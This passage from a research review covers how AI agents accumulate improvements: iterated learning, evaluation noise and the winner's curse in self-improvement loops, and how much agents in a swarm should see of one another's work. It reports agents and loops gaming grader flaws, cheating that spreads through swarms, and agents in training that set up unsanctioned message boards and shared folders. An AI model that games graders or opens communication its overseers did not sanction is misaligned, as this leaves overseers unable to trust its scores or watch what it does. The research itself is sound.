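Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved a strong version of this. Their learners start with a *prior*, the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. Each learner updates the prior on what its predecessor produced, picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces new data for the next learner. After enough generations, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis equals the hypothesis's prior probability, regardless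 of the evidence at the start of the chain.

Their simplest example has two languages, but the same calculation works for two readings of a lamp, a true one and one that agents tend to expect. Using invented numbers, suppose that an agent whose predecessor has the true reading switches to the expected one 30% of the time, and that an agent whose predecessor has the expected reading switches to the true one 10% of the time. In the long run, the share of agents with the true reading is:

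0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%

This result does not depend on the starting point. If the first agent has the true reading, the chance that a later agent also has it is 70% after one handoff, 52% after two and 31% after five.

Passing on more information slows this drift. In a model by Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, learners estimate an average from *m* noisy observations. With each handoff, the influence of the original evidence shrinks by the factor

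c = 1 / (1 + v/m)

where v is the variance of the observations divided by the variance of the prior. If v = 1, passing on four observations gives c = 0.8, and passing on 40 gives about 0.98. After ten handoffs, 11% of the original influence remains with four observations and 78% with 40.

Griffiths and colleagues then tested the idea on people. Participants learned how two quantities were related, and their answers became the examples for the next person. In the original examples, one quantity fell as the other rose, but people tend to expect both to rise together. All five chains that passed on four examples switched to the expected pattern within ten generations. Ten other chains used 40 examples, some with repeats, and six still had the original pattern after 11 generations. This fits Liu's finding that longer notes help.

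The theory fits other parts of Liu's results less well. The late notes from gpt-6.1-sol left out more than 40% of the facts but got only 6% wrong, whereas false statements should build up if agents were drifting towards what they expected. Errors may be rare partly because each agent also plays its own life, so it has new evidence to check the note against.

*Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet* (Beppu and Griffiths, 2009) used mathematics and human participants to study chains in which each learner also receives new evidence. Knowledge accumulated when learners could tell one another how plausible different hypotheses were, but not when they could only watch what earlier learners did.

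On that account, a list of what is confirmed, ruled out and still open should have helped Liu's agents, but it didn't. A likely reason is that learners in such mathematical models already have the right hypothesis among their options and only have to judge how probable it is. An agent in an unfamiliar world has to think of the right hypothesis first, and its list can include only hypotheses it has already thought of.

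### Inheritance through weights

Models can also inherit knowledge through training. In Zhuang's *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, small models gained about 13 points on average when they trained on answers that their peers had checked, but only about 4 when they had the shared memory and no training. Zhuang concludes that stored solutions help only temporarily and that lasting gains come from changing the weights.

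This probably understates what fixed models can gain from stored text. The memory held solutions to particular problems, which may not help much with the next one. In Liu's worlds, every model scored at least 4.61 out of 5 without training when given a prepared note with the general rules.

An unplanned case from 2026 resembles cumulative self-improvement, but here too, differences in weights make the evidence imperfect. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training began leaving one another messages on an unsanctioned board in May. The company cleared the board in July, and agents in a security evaluation then started another. METR and the research group Redwood Research counted 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the new board (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A later group of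 agents found the material and built on it. However, the first group was still in training, so later agents may have inherited its habits through their weights rather than its messages. The last group also used a newer model, which could account for much of what it achieved.

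## Telling real improvements from noise

Most systems test each changed artifact on a set of tasks. If agents solve more of the tasks with it than with the current version, the system keeps it for later agents to use.

This doesn't work well because the same artifact can get different scores. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, with the same weights and instructions. Switching off the random choice doesn't fully prevent this. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, gave an unchanged model the same 200 maths problems twice with random choice switched off, and 7.5% of its answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The main cause was that servers process many requests together. In a further test, sending one request at a time cut the rate from 8% to 2%.

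### How a lucky score wins

Suppose agents solve 50% of tasks with one version of a skill and 55% with another, and the system tries each version once on each of 20 tasks. The better version scores higher only about 56% of the time. The two tie 12% of the time, and the worse version scores higher the other 32%.

Choosing among more candidates makes the winning score less reliable. If four candidates are equally good and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average. With 16 candidates, the average excess rises to about 18 points. This effect is called the *winner's curse*, and it occurs because the candidate with the highest score usually had good luck.

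*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. When a loop used the same 16 test items throughout, its final score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 test items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements, depending on the model and task. A loop that starts from a good artifact therefore has few real gains to find and many chances to accept a version that is no better but scored higher by luck. On two tasks, loops that started from a competent instruction and used 16 test items recorded average gains of 12.5 and 14.1 points over four runs per task, but accuracy on held-out items changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points, respectively.

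### Two sources of variation

The largest study of this problem is *The Resolution Hypothesis* (November 2026), by Zeng, Lan and colleagues (a different team from EpiCon's). They hypothesize that agents already propose good changes, and that progress stalls because noisy tests can't identify them. A test's *resolution* is the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise.

Zeng and colleagues tested seven methods with up to six models. GEPA, ReasoningBank, SkillOpt-Lite and Trace2Skill change text that the agent reads (the last two write skills), while Meta-Harness, AHE and HarnessLens change the harness. The benchmarks were ALFWorld (a simulated household), SpreadsheetBench, OfficeQA (questions about US Treasury documents) and Terminal-Bench. The study covered 1,030 *evolution runs*, in each of which a method develops a starting artifact into a final one. The researchers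 usually ran a method 8 times in each setting and tested every final artifact 8 or 16 times on held-out tasks.

This design separates two kinds of variation:

- **Evaluation noise (σ, sigma)** is the standard deviation of the scores when someone tests the same artifact repeatedly.
- **Run-to-run variation (τ, tau)** is the standard deviation in true quality among the artifacts that separate runs of the same method produce. True quality means the average score over many tests.

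The variance of a score from one run and one test is σ² + τ². For GEPA with GPT-5.4 nano on ALFWorld, σ was 2.9 points and τ was 7.4, so the combined standard deviation was 7.9 points. GEPA raised the score by an average of 12.2 points, from 48.4% to 60.6%, but a researcher who ran it once and tested the result once could easily have recorded a gain of 4 points or 20.

Memory can increase the variation between runs, because a chance event early in a run affects the lessons that agents write and therefore how they do later tasks. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, ran two memory methods three times each on web tasks. In 17 of 24 comparisons, scores varied more between runs with memory than without it. On one set of 180 tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with the ReasoningBank memory method.

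ReasoningBank's average gain on WebArena was only 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. Its developers had found gains of 5 to 8 points with older models. The newer agent without memory did slightly better than the best of those older agents with memory, so there was less room to improve. The gain also depended on the order of the tasks. The standard order runs roughly from easy to hard, and when Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the gain became a loss of 4.5 points.

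### How many runs a comparison needs

To compare two methods fairly, researchers have to run each one several times. Zeng and colleagues give the minimum number of runs per method, N, as:

N ≥ 2((z₁ + z₂)/Δ)²(τ² + σ²)

Here Δ (delta) is the true difference between the methods. The value of z₁ sets the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and z₂ sets the chance of detecting one that does. For a 5% risk and an 80% chance, they are 1.96 and 0.84. With a combined standard deviation of 4.1 points and a true difference of 3.4 points:

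N ≥ 2 × (2.8/3.4)² × 4.1² ≈ 22.8

So each method needs 23 runs. The 3.4 points are the median lead of a new method over its strongest competitor in a survey of 171 results from nine papers. Only 6 of those results averaged more than one evolution run, and none included an estimate of the variation.

| Benchmark | Runs to detect 1.2 points | 3.4 points | 6.6 points | 3.4 points, if each artifact is tested many times | How often one run per method identifies the best of four |
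|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 9 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 | 3 | 33% |

Picking the best of four methods from single runs on Terminal-Bench is hardly more accurate than guessing at random, which would be right 25% of the time. Testing each artifact many times helps a lot there because most of the variation is evaluation noise. It helps less on ALFWorld, where separate runs produce artifacts of very different quality.

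This affects how much weight to give AHE's 7.3-point gain with GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench. Zeng and colleagues ran AHE eight times with each of three other models and tested the results on 53 held-out tasks. The average score changed by −4.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.8 with GPT-5.6 Luna and +4.8 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Their runs had five rounds instead of ten and fewer tasks to learn from, so they aren't an exact replication.

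### Good proposals and near-random choices

Zeng and colleagues tested whether agents propose useful changes at all. They had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 100 skills based on ten Terminal-Bench tasks, then tried each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. If the skill that truly works best for each task is always chosen from a random draw, the estimated success rate rises from 49.2% with one skill drawn to 61.8% with all 100.

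Most of this rise comes from luck in the test results. If all 100 skills had been equally good, the same calculation would have reached 58.4%, so only 3.4 points reflect real differences between skills. The researchers also point to one skill that scored 57.5% across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average. Luck could explain most of that lead too, since the top score among 100 equally good skills, each tried 160 times, could be up to 10 points above the average. The pool contains useful skills, but the evidence for large differences between them is weak.

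A second experiment tested whether the usual selection rules can find the better skills. The researchers tried another 100 skills on 11 tasks, showed each rule the first one or two attempts, and measured true quality from the remaining attempts. When a rule had to choose between two skills, it picked the better one about half the time:

| Selection rule | Picks the better skill |
|---|---|
| Result of one attempt | 49.7% |
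| SkillOpt-Lite's and GEPA's own rules, two attempts | 48.6% |
| A language model that reads the log of one attempt | 45.4% to 49.0% |

The rules had very little information to use, because one attempt at a task either passes or fails. Many skills therefore tie, and the choice between them is random. Scoring each skill on a whole set of tasks gives a loop more information for choosing between them.

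A third experiment therefore examined complete loops. Zeng and colleagues ran SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA eight times each with each of two models, then retested every version the loops had accepted. By the end, the loops had recorded average gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points on their 18 validation tasks. On retesting, the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. The retests used the same 18 tasks, so most of the recorded gains were noise, not real improvements that failed to carry over to new tasks.

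The accepted changes also made the runs diverge. All runs of a method began with the same artifact, but by the final round their true quality had a standard deviation of 2 to 5 points.

These three experiments used only Terminal-Bench, where evaluation noise is highest, and the pools of skills came from one model. The study also didn't include the strongest models from the leading laboratories. Stronger models may give more consistent results, although the noise on Terminal-Bench was about the same for all three models tested there.

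### Why the largest gains were easy to find

Some papers report gains of 10 to 40 points, which are far too large to be luck. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest gains on 12 benchmarks with three models. They read the improved artifacts, picked the instruction that seemed most responsible for each gain, and added it to the original agent as a single rule, usually one sentence long. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain above 3 points, the added rule recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

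The rule often exploited a flaw in the grading. On SpreadsheetBench, for example, the grader couldn't read the result of a formula and treated the cell as empty, so agents learned to write plain values. When the researchers fixed such flaws and regraded the same artifacts, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. The table shows four cases with GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Benchmark and flaw | Original agent | Improved agent | Original agent plus one rule | Original agent, repaired grading | Improved agent, repaired grading |
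|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench: formulas count as empty | 35.3 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 69.4 | 75.3 |
| OfficeQA: the instructions omit the required answer format | 35.5 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 60.9 |
| LiveMathematicianBench: one answer option is correct whenever it appears | 37.0 | 73.8 | 46.7 | 60.8 | 59.6 |
| HotpotQA: correct answers in other words count as wrong | 51.2 | 57.9 | 63.8 | 83.8 | 89.2 |

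The loops found these shortcuts because a single change helped on most tasks, and even a noisy test can detect a gain that large. Under the original SpreadsheetBench grader, writing values instead of formulas was worth about 30 points, and all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano found it. The repaired grader couldn't evaluate some functions, so writing values was still worth about 6 points. But 6 points is only two or three tasks in a validation set of 39, and just 2 of 12 new artifacts kept the habit.

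Some large gains were real. On HotpotQA, 5.5 to 7.6 points remained after the repair because GEPA's prompts helped models find more of the right articles. On ALFWorld, AHE and Meta-Harness raised the scores of two models by 16 to 32 points. The starting harness had kept only the last two steps of the agent's history, and one run that changed only this setting gained 29 points.

The researchers audited all six benchmarks from GEPA's original paper. They found grading flaws in three, including HotpotQA, and none in the other three, so part of GEPA's published average improvement is real. They chose each rule after reading the artifact. Their test shows that one rule is usually enough to reproduce a gain, but the artifacts may contain other useful advice.

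### Better tests and stricter acceptance

Repeating the tests is the simplest remedy. Zeng and colleagues ran SkillOpt-Lite 16 times, averaging 16 attempts at every validation task instead of relying on one. The mean final score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best final artifact's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single attempts, an ordinary candidate sometimes got a lucky score of around 80% that later candidates couldn't beat, so the loop stalled within four rounds.

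Averaging 16 attempts takes 16 times as much compute as running one, but a system doesn't have to test every candidate that thoroughly. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) suggest testing all candidates on a small test set, then retesting only the best 20% on a larger one. They estimate that this takes half as much compute as testing every candidate on the larger set.

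A larger test set can help too. In Hu and Tang's loops, using 256 items instead of 16 raised the true gain on a question-sorting task by 10.5 points for one model and 6.4 for another. It made no clear difference on maths problems. Researchers who only want to estimate the final gain without bias can test the first and last versions on a small set that the loop never uses. With 64 such items, the average bias disappeared, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

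Finer checks measure what an agent does during a task as well as whether it succeeds. One check measures the share of the agent's own test commands that display their error messages instead of hiding them. Between attempts, the variance of this share was 13 to 57 times smaller than the variance of success. Such checks can show that a new skill has changed an agent's behavior. But displaying more error messages doesn't necessarily help an agent solve more tasks, so a system that selected for this alone could keep bad changes.

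Systems can also demand stronger evidence before they accept a change. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a rule that works like a series of bets:

1. Give both versions the same problems, and ignore any problem that both solve or both fail.
2. Start with a stake of 1. On each remaining problem, bet half the stake that the new version is the one that solved it. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
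3. Accept the new version as soon as the stake reaches 20. Reject it if the problems run out first.

Eight wins in a row raise the stake above 20 (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6), and so do 15 wins and 4 losses. If the new version is no better, the bets are fair or unfavorable, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds even though the system checks the stake after every problem and stops as soon as the stake reaches 20.

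ZayxShawn tested PACE on small Qwen models that rewrote their own prompts. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a large real improvement. The usual rule, which keeps any change that raises the score, accepted about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% didn't help. PACE accepted only the real improvement. In another experiment, there was no large improvement to find. The usual rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE accepted almost none. The changes accepted by the usual rule lowered the weakest model's accuracy by 4.9 points.

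PACE can miss small improvements. Suppose the new version wins 60% of the problems on which the two versions differ. Ten bets then typically include six wins and four losses, which multiply the stake by 1.5⁶ × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.71, so the stake tends to shrink even though the new version is better. The stake tends to grow only when the new version wins more than about 63% of these problems. When ZayxShawn reduced the available improvement to about 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them and the usual rule all 18.

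The 1-in-20 limit applies to each decision separately, so a long run can still collect errors. Hu and Tang add that the limit no longer holds if the system first picks the best of several candidates or keeps reusing the same problems. They tested three other strict acceptance rules over complete runs, and none ended with better results than keeping whichever version scored higher. One of them, a standard significance test, missed 7.4 and 12.3 points of real improvement for two models on the question-sorting task. Strict rules prevent pointless changes, but there is little evidence so far that they produce better agents.

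### Program search with repeatable scores

Selection is much easier when the same program gets the same score every time. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for programs that solve a given problem. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and scoring code. Language models then write modified versions of programs from a database, the scoring code runs them, and only the highest-ranked correct programs go into the database.

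One of AlphaEvolve's targets was matrix multiplication, a basic operation in computing. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known method for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than before. Anyone can count the multiplications and confirm that the answer is right. Repeating the check gives the same result, so each improvement is a secure starting point for the next.

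*Kernels*, small programs that run on graphics chips and similar processors, are also well suited to this approach. *Kernel-Smith* (2026) points out that a computer can check both their correctness and their speed automatically. Timings vary a little, but they are easy to repeat. *CAKE* (2026) reports that agents made one kernel 1.274 times as fast as the baseline on average across four matrix sizes, though it was still slower for one size. Further work on that size raised its speed from 0.94 to 1.02 times the baseline and the average to 1.334. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that speed-ups at Meta were mostly 1.2 to 2 times and that development time fell from weeks to hours.

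As with Carlini's compiler, these gains accumulate in the product. They are evidence that reliable selection lets improvements build up, but not that the agents become more capable.

Selection may also contribute less than it seems. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with a simpler method on nine maths problems, at $20 per problem. The simpler method shows the model a random choice of earlier programs that ran successfully, and uses scores only to pick the best program at the end. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the exact count is uncertain. On one problem, a better formulation written by people improved the result far more than any search method had.

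Repeatable scoring doesn't prevent cheating either, because a program that exploits a flaw in the scoring code will get the same undeserved score every time. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* reports that more capable models wrote such programs more often. Zeng and colleagues tested only changes to agents, so they leave open whether noise also limits program search.

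### Improvement without selection

Artifacts can improve even when nobody selects the better ones. To measure this, an experiment needs a control group in which agents rewrite artifacts and pass them on as usual, but the survivors are chosen at random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included such a control.

Each population had 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent attempted the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. In one market, agents paid for wrong answers. In another, they paid for each output token but not for wrong answers. Agents that went bankrupt dropped out, and the model replaced them by rewriting the prompts of the most profitable survivors. The model had no information about the market or any agent's results. In the control group,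 two randomly chosen agents dropped out each round, and the model rewrote the prompts of randomly chosen survivors.

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the market, which selected for accuracy, and by 29 points in the control group, which had no selection. The market finished 27 points ahead. Without the control group, the whole 57-point gain would have seemed to come from selection. Accuracy probably rose without selection because the model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, which leads agents to write out more of their working. In all three conditions, agents that used more tokens were usually more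 accurate.

The rise in the control group was not statistically significant, with only ten runs per condition, so its true size is uncertain. The difference in final accuracy between the accuracy market and the control group was significant. The study used one model and one kind of arithmetic, and the tendency to elaborate could be weaker with other models or tasks. On a task where short answers work better, this tendency could make an unselected population worse, and a comparison with round 1 would then understate the effect of selection.

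## How much agents should see of one another's work

Selection also happens inside a swarm, whenever an agent copies the best of the other agents' results. Copying spreads a good result to everyone sooner, but an agent that copies usually stops developing its own idea, so fewer agents search independently for the next good result.

### Full and sparse visibility

If six agents in a circle are each writing a program for the same problem, *full visibility* means that each agent can read the programs and scores of the other five. *Sparse visibility* means that it can read those of only a few others, in this case its two neighbours.

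Agent 1 writes a program that scores 70. Agent 4, on the opposite side of the ring, has a different approach that scores only 65 so far but would reach 80 with two more rounds of work. With full visibility, agent 4 sees agent 1's program at once and may switch to it. If it does, all six agents improve the same program, and none of them finds the one that would score 80. With sparse visibility, agent 1's program reaches agents 2 and 6 first, then 3 and 5, and gets to agent 4 only in the third round. By then agent 4's program scores 80 and starts to spread back toward agent 1.

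A sparse network can spread a discovery quickly. If 32 agents each exchange work with three others, a discovery can reach 3 agents after one round, 9 after two, 21 after three and all 31 others after four. With six connections each, two rounds can be enough. But a discovery spreads beyond an agent only if that agent adopts it.

### Thirty-two agents on one problem

*Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely* (Bakker, December 2026) tested swarms of 32 coding agents on a hard optimization problem from the ALE-Bench benchmark. Each agent could see the attempts and scores of all the other agents in some runs, but of only three or six other agents in other runs. Nothing else differed between the conditions.

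With full visibility, over half of the agents ended up working on descendants of a single program, and this happened about twice as fast as in a sparse network. That program's lineage was only slightly ahead when the swarm settled on it, so small early differences, perhaps just luck, seem to have decided what most of the swarm did next. Scores on held-out tests then levelled off in the swarms with full visibility, while the sparse networks kept separate lineages for longer and continued to improve. From then on, the sparse networks gained 5 to 16 times as much on those tests, though this ratio is large partly because the other swarms gained so little.

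Full visibility also spread cheating. The agents measured their progress with a local grader, and once one agent found a way to game it, nearly every other agent copied the trick. More than 90% of the swarm's late gains then did not carry over to the held-out tests. This happened in all four fully visible runs, whereas sparse networks stopped the spread in 12 of 13 runs. If visibility made no difference, the chance that the five affected runs would include all four fully visible ones would be about 0.2%. A likely reason is that everyone sees the top of a shared scoreboard, while a trick in a sparse network has to spread through one small group of neighbours after another.

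The early convergence also appeared when Bakker prevented agents from gaming the grader, so gaming wasn't the cause. A smaller set of runs with a different model and problem showed the same pattern. But each agent wrote about a million output tokens, which limited the experiment to three or four runs per condition, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise found that cheating to pass an automated check arises spontaneously among agents and spreads very easily between them. It proposes a social explanation, in which other agents may take a check's acceptance of a cheat as a sign of what the group tolerates.

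### Copying when each agent pays its own way

Bakker compared more visibility with less, but didn't ask whether agents that share do better than agents that never see one another's work. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (September 2026), Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques asked this about agents that each have their own tasks and are scored only on those. Looking at another agent's work uses tokens, as does searching alone, so they counted the tokens used by every agent and compared groups that could copy with groups that couldn't, at the same total number of tokens.

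The first experiment used a simple game in which ten agents choose among 25 options for 100 rounds. Each option has a hidden average payoff. Before choosing, an agent may look at what one other agent chose last time and what that agent earned. A short handwritten rule that included looking at others earned about 0.26 more per round than a similar rule without it, so copying helps in this game.

Three small language models got no such benefit. At equal cost, the differences between copying and solitary groups were not statistically significant. When agents running on GPT-OSS-20B copied an option, 93% of the time it was better than anything they had found alone, but the group tried far fewer options, which left less to copy later. Agents running on Qwen3-14B spent so many tokens on whether and whom to copy that they never made a choice in 19% of rounds, compared with 2% when they worked alone.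 Forcing agents to explore fixed the lack of exploration, and reserving tokens for the choice fixed the missed choices, but neither made copying groups reliably better than solitary ones.

In a second experiment, groups of five agents with fixed weights wrote skills for IFBench, a test of following several precise instructions at once. In each of 49 rounds, an agent could revise a skill, test one, or leave its skills unchanged. Agents in the social groups could also copy another agent's latest skill.

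| | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds spent looking at another agent's skill | 36% | 8% |
| Effect of copying on accuracy, averaged over the run | +0.2 points | +1.3 points |
| Effect on accuracy at equal cost | +0.1 points | +1.0 point |
| Lineages left at the end, agents alone | 4.8 | 5 |
| Lineages left at the end, agents that could copy | 1 | 2.3 |

A lineage here means all the skills that descend from one first revision of the starting file. Neither gain at equal resource use was statistically significant. GLM found useful skills sooner with copying, but agents working alone had caught up by the end. GPT-OSS used about a third fewer learning tokens with copying, partly because a copied skill comes with its score, while a newly revised one must be tested on 100 examples.

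The agents did build on one another's work. At the end, 83% of the GPT-OSS skills and 57% of the GLM skills had been revised by one agent, copied by another and then revised again. By this measure, the groups had the chain of inheritance that cumulative improvement requires, but it didn't produce better results than separate searches would have.

The timing of copying also mattered. When Jha and colleagues gave each GLM agent exactly four chances to copy, groups that spread them over the run finished 2.4 points above groups that used them all in the first ten rounds. This is probably because later copies more often contained something new. In the spread-out groups, 96% of the copied skills differed from the starting file, compared with 79% in the early groups.

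Fixed rules for when to copy also worked fairly well. They used 76% to 78% fewer learning tokens than a search program run separately for each agent, and their final accuracy was within about a point of the search program's. Choosing a source at random worked about as well as choosing one by past results. The weakness therefore seems to be in how models decide when to copy, at least for the inexpensive models tested.

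### Whether agents share without being told

An agent can copy only what others share. *s3* (2026) trains the weights of whole swarms. When agents were rewarded only for their own answers, each could wait for others to share, and when every agent waited, nobody shared. Rewarding agents for any teammate's success removed the problem.

Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, tested whether models with fixed weights would share information voluntarily. Five copies of one model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions. For each function, an agent could choose eight inputs and see the results. The instructions mentioned a message board but didn't tell agents to use it or describe its other users, and each agent's score depended only on its own predictions.

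Models from all five companies in the test posted messages. GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 per run, Google's Argon 4 about 29 and GPT-6.1 Sol about 28. Claude Fable 5.1 posted about 5, and three other Claude models posted none. GPT-6 Luna also posted none. Models that did better alone generally posted more.

Only three of the 13 models gained much from the board. Argon's average score rose from 0.629 to 0.943, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what an agent gets by always guessing the average. Sol gained 0.113 and Astra 0.104. Here all five agents had the same functions, so together they could collect 40 measurements of each instead of 8. Sharing measurements helped more than copying skills did in the experiments by Jha and colleagues, perhaps because it gives every agent more evidence while leaving it to choose its own solution.

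Eichhorn and colleagues also varied how many functions the agents shared and how many inputs they could try. Agents posted more when their tasks overlapped more, and least when they could try the most inputs on their own. People and other animals also tend to rely on others more when learning alone is hard and others' information is relevant.

Agents communicated even without a board. In an imitation of the Hugging Face incident, the researchers put a note from an invented agent in a shared folder that the instructions didn't mention. Some agents found the folder and used it to communicate. Leaving out a messaging tool therefore doesn't necessarily make agents independent.

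### Teams that pursue one result

Sharing looks better when a group needs only one good result. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents without assigned roles shared a folder while working on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. A team solved as many puzzles as a group of independent agents four times its size, and the advantage grew with the size of the team.

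The teams also did better on two problems where solutions can always be improved. Four communicating agents scored 0.922 at fitting irregular tiles into a space, while the best of four independent agents scored 0.893 and the previous record was 0.894. A team also shrank a program that recognises handwritten digits to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best independent agent and 2,461 for the best human solution. But Park and colleagues warn that independent agents may do better when computation is limited or when there is no clear measure of progress.

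Team size matters as well. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 independent agents, ten teams of ten, and one team of 100. Every agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B for 12 hours. Members of a team shared a forum but couldn't see other teams, and only the best result counted.

The best of ten teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks. This comparison amounts to a single trial per task because it used all ten teams run on each one. At 50 agents, where the researchers could average over different sets of five teams, teams won on 11 of 12 tasks. Ten teams of ten also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers ran large teams, by 8% to 30%. Large teams did worse with 100 members than with 64.

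A simple formula explains most of this. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of N attempts is:

expected best = average score + a × standard deviation

The factor a grows slowly with the number of attempts: it is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. On one task, which involved classifying the points of a network, an independent agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The expected best results are:

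- **100 independent agents:** 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7
- **Ten teams of ten:** 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1

The teams have only a tenth as many attempts, but their higher average more than makes up for it. A single team of 100 has only one attempt, so it can't choose the luckiest of several outcomes. The formula predicts a 13% lead for the small teams on this task, and the measured lead was 17%. It correctly predicted whether teams or independent agents would win on nine of the 12 tasks.

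Having ten agents explains only part of the higher average. On the same task, the best of ten independent agents scored 69.1 on average, ten points below a typical team, and the same pattern held on eight of the 12 tasks. Two agents that shared notes for six hours also beat one agent that worked for 12. Putting an agent in charge of assigning the work made teams worse.

Anthropic compared a coordinating swarm with independent agents in a search for software vulnerabilities. Agents in the swarm built themselves tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. But the swarm could choose where to look, while each independent agent had an assigned area, which may explain some of the difference in how they worked. The task also suits a swarm because one agent's missed bug doesn't spoil another's work, whereas in programming one agent's mistake often can. Eichhorn and colleagues describe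 a test called CooperBench, in which agents told to coordinate their changes to shared code got no reliable benefit from communicating.

A search for unusual electronic materials had similar conditions and a clearer result. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), a swarm beat isolated agents with the same instructions, quota and tools. The paper attributes this to the breadth of the search, the recombination of ideas and agents building on one another's findings. Enough independent agents can also search broadly, but they can't recombine or build on one another's findings without seeing them.

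### Simulated societies with lasting artifacts

In some experiments, the agents have no single problem to solve. Pal, Wang and Buehler built SwarmWorld, a simulated world that serves as shared memory, where agents develop technologies and leave them for others to find. In *SwarmWorld*, a commentary published in August, Downes (2026) quotes their conclusion that interaction helps most when success depends on "building and maintaining a technological ecology". Interaction helps less when the only aim is to find one record-setting object, and agents searching alone remain a serious alternative for that task.

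Nobody gave the agents in SwarmWorld roles, but some became explorers, builders or maintainers. They settled into a pattern of contact between full visibility and isolation, with clusters of agents around particular technologies, a few local hubs and some links between clusters. This resembles Bakker's sparse networks, except that the agents produced the structure themselves.

In *TerraLingua*, agents must gather energy to survive, and they can reproduce. Over many lifetimes, later agents modified the texts that earlier ones had left behind, which formed branching lineages. Shared norms, a division of labour and attempts at government also appeared. Outcomes varied widely between runs, and the researchers could trace some of the differences to particular innovations and forms of organisation. This shows that lasting texts can support a growing culture among fixed models, but the agents had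 no common task for measuring whether later generations were more capable. Some of the evidence also depends on another language model's reading of the logs.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different things. Bakker found that full visibility was worse than partial visibility, while Park and colleagues found that sharing was better than none. These findings can both be true if the best amount of sharing is somewhere between none and full. The results from Wang and colleagues fit this well, because their teams of ten share everything inside the team and nothing outside it. *TerraLingua* also cites earlier work in which groups of language models innovated most when members were only partly connected. But none of these studies gives a general rule for how many connections an agent should have.

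How much agents should see also depends on how much time and how many tokens they have. Full visibility spreads an early lead quickly, so a short experiment may end before the loss of diversity hurts the swarm's results. Bakker's sparse networks showed much of their advantage only after the fully visible swarms had stalled. Communication also uses tokens. An agent with hours to work has time to read its teammates' notes, but the Qwen agents in the game with 25 options had 4,096 tokens per round and often used them up before choosing.

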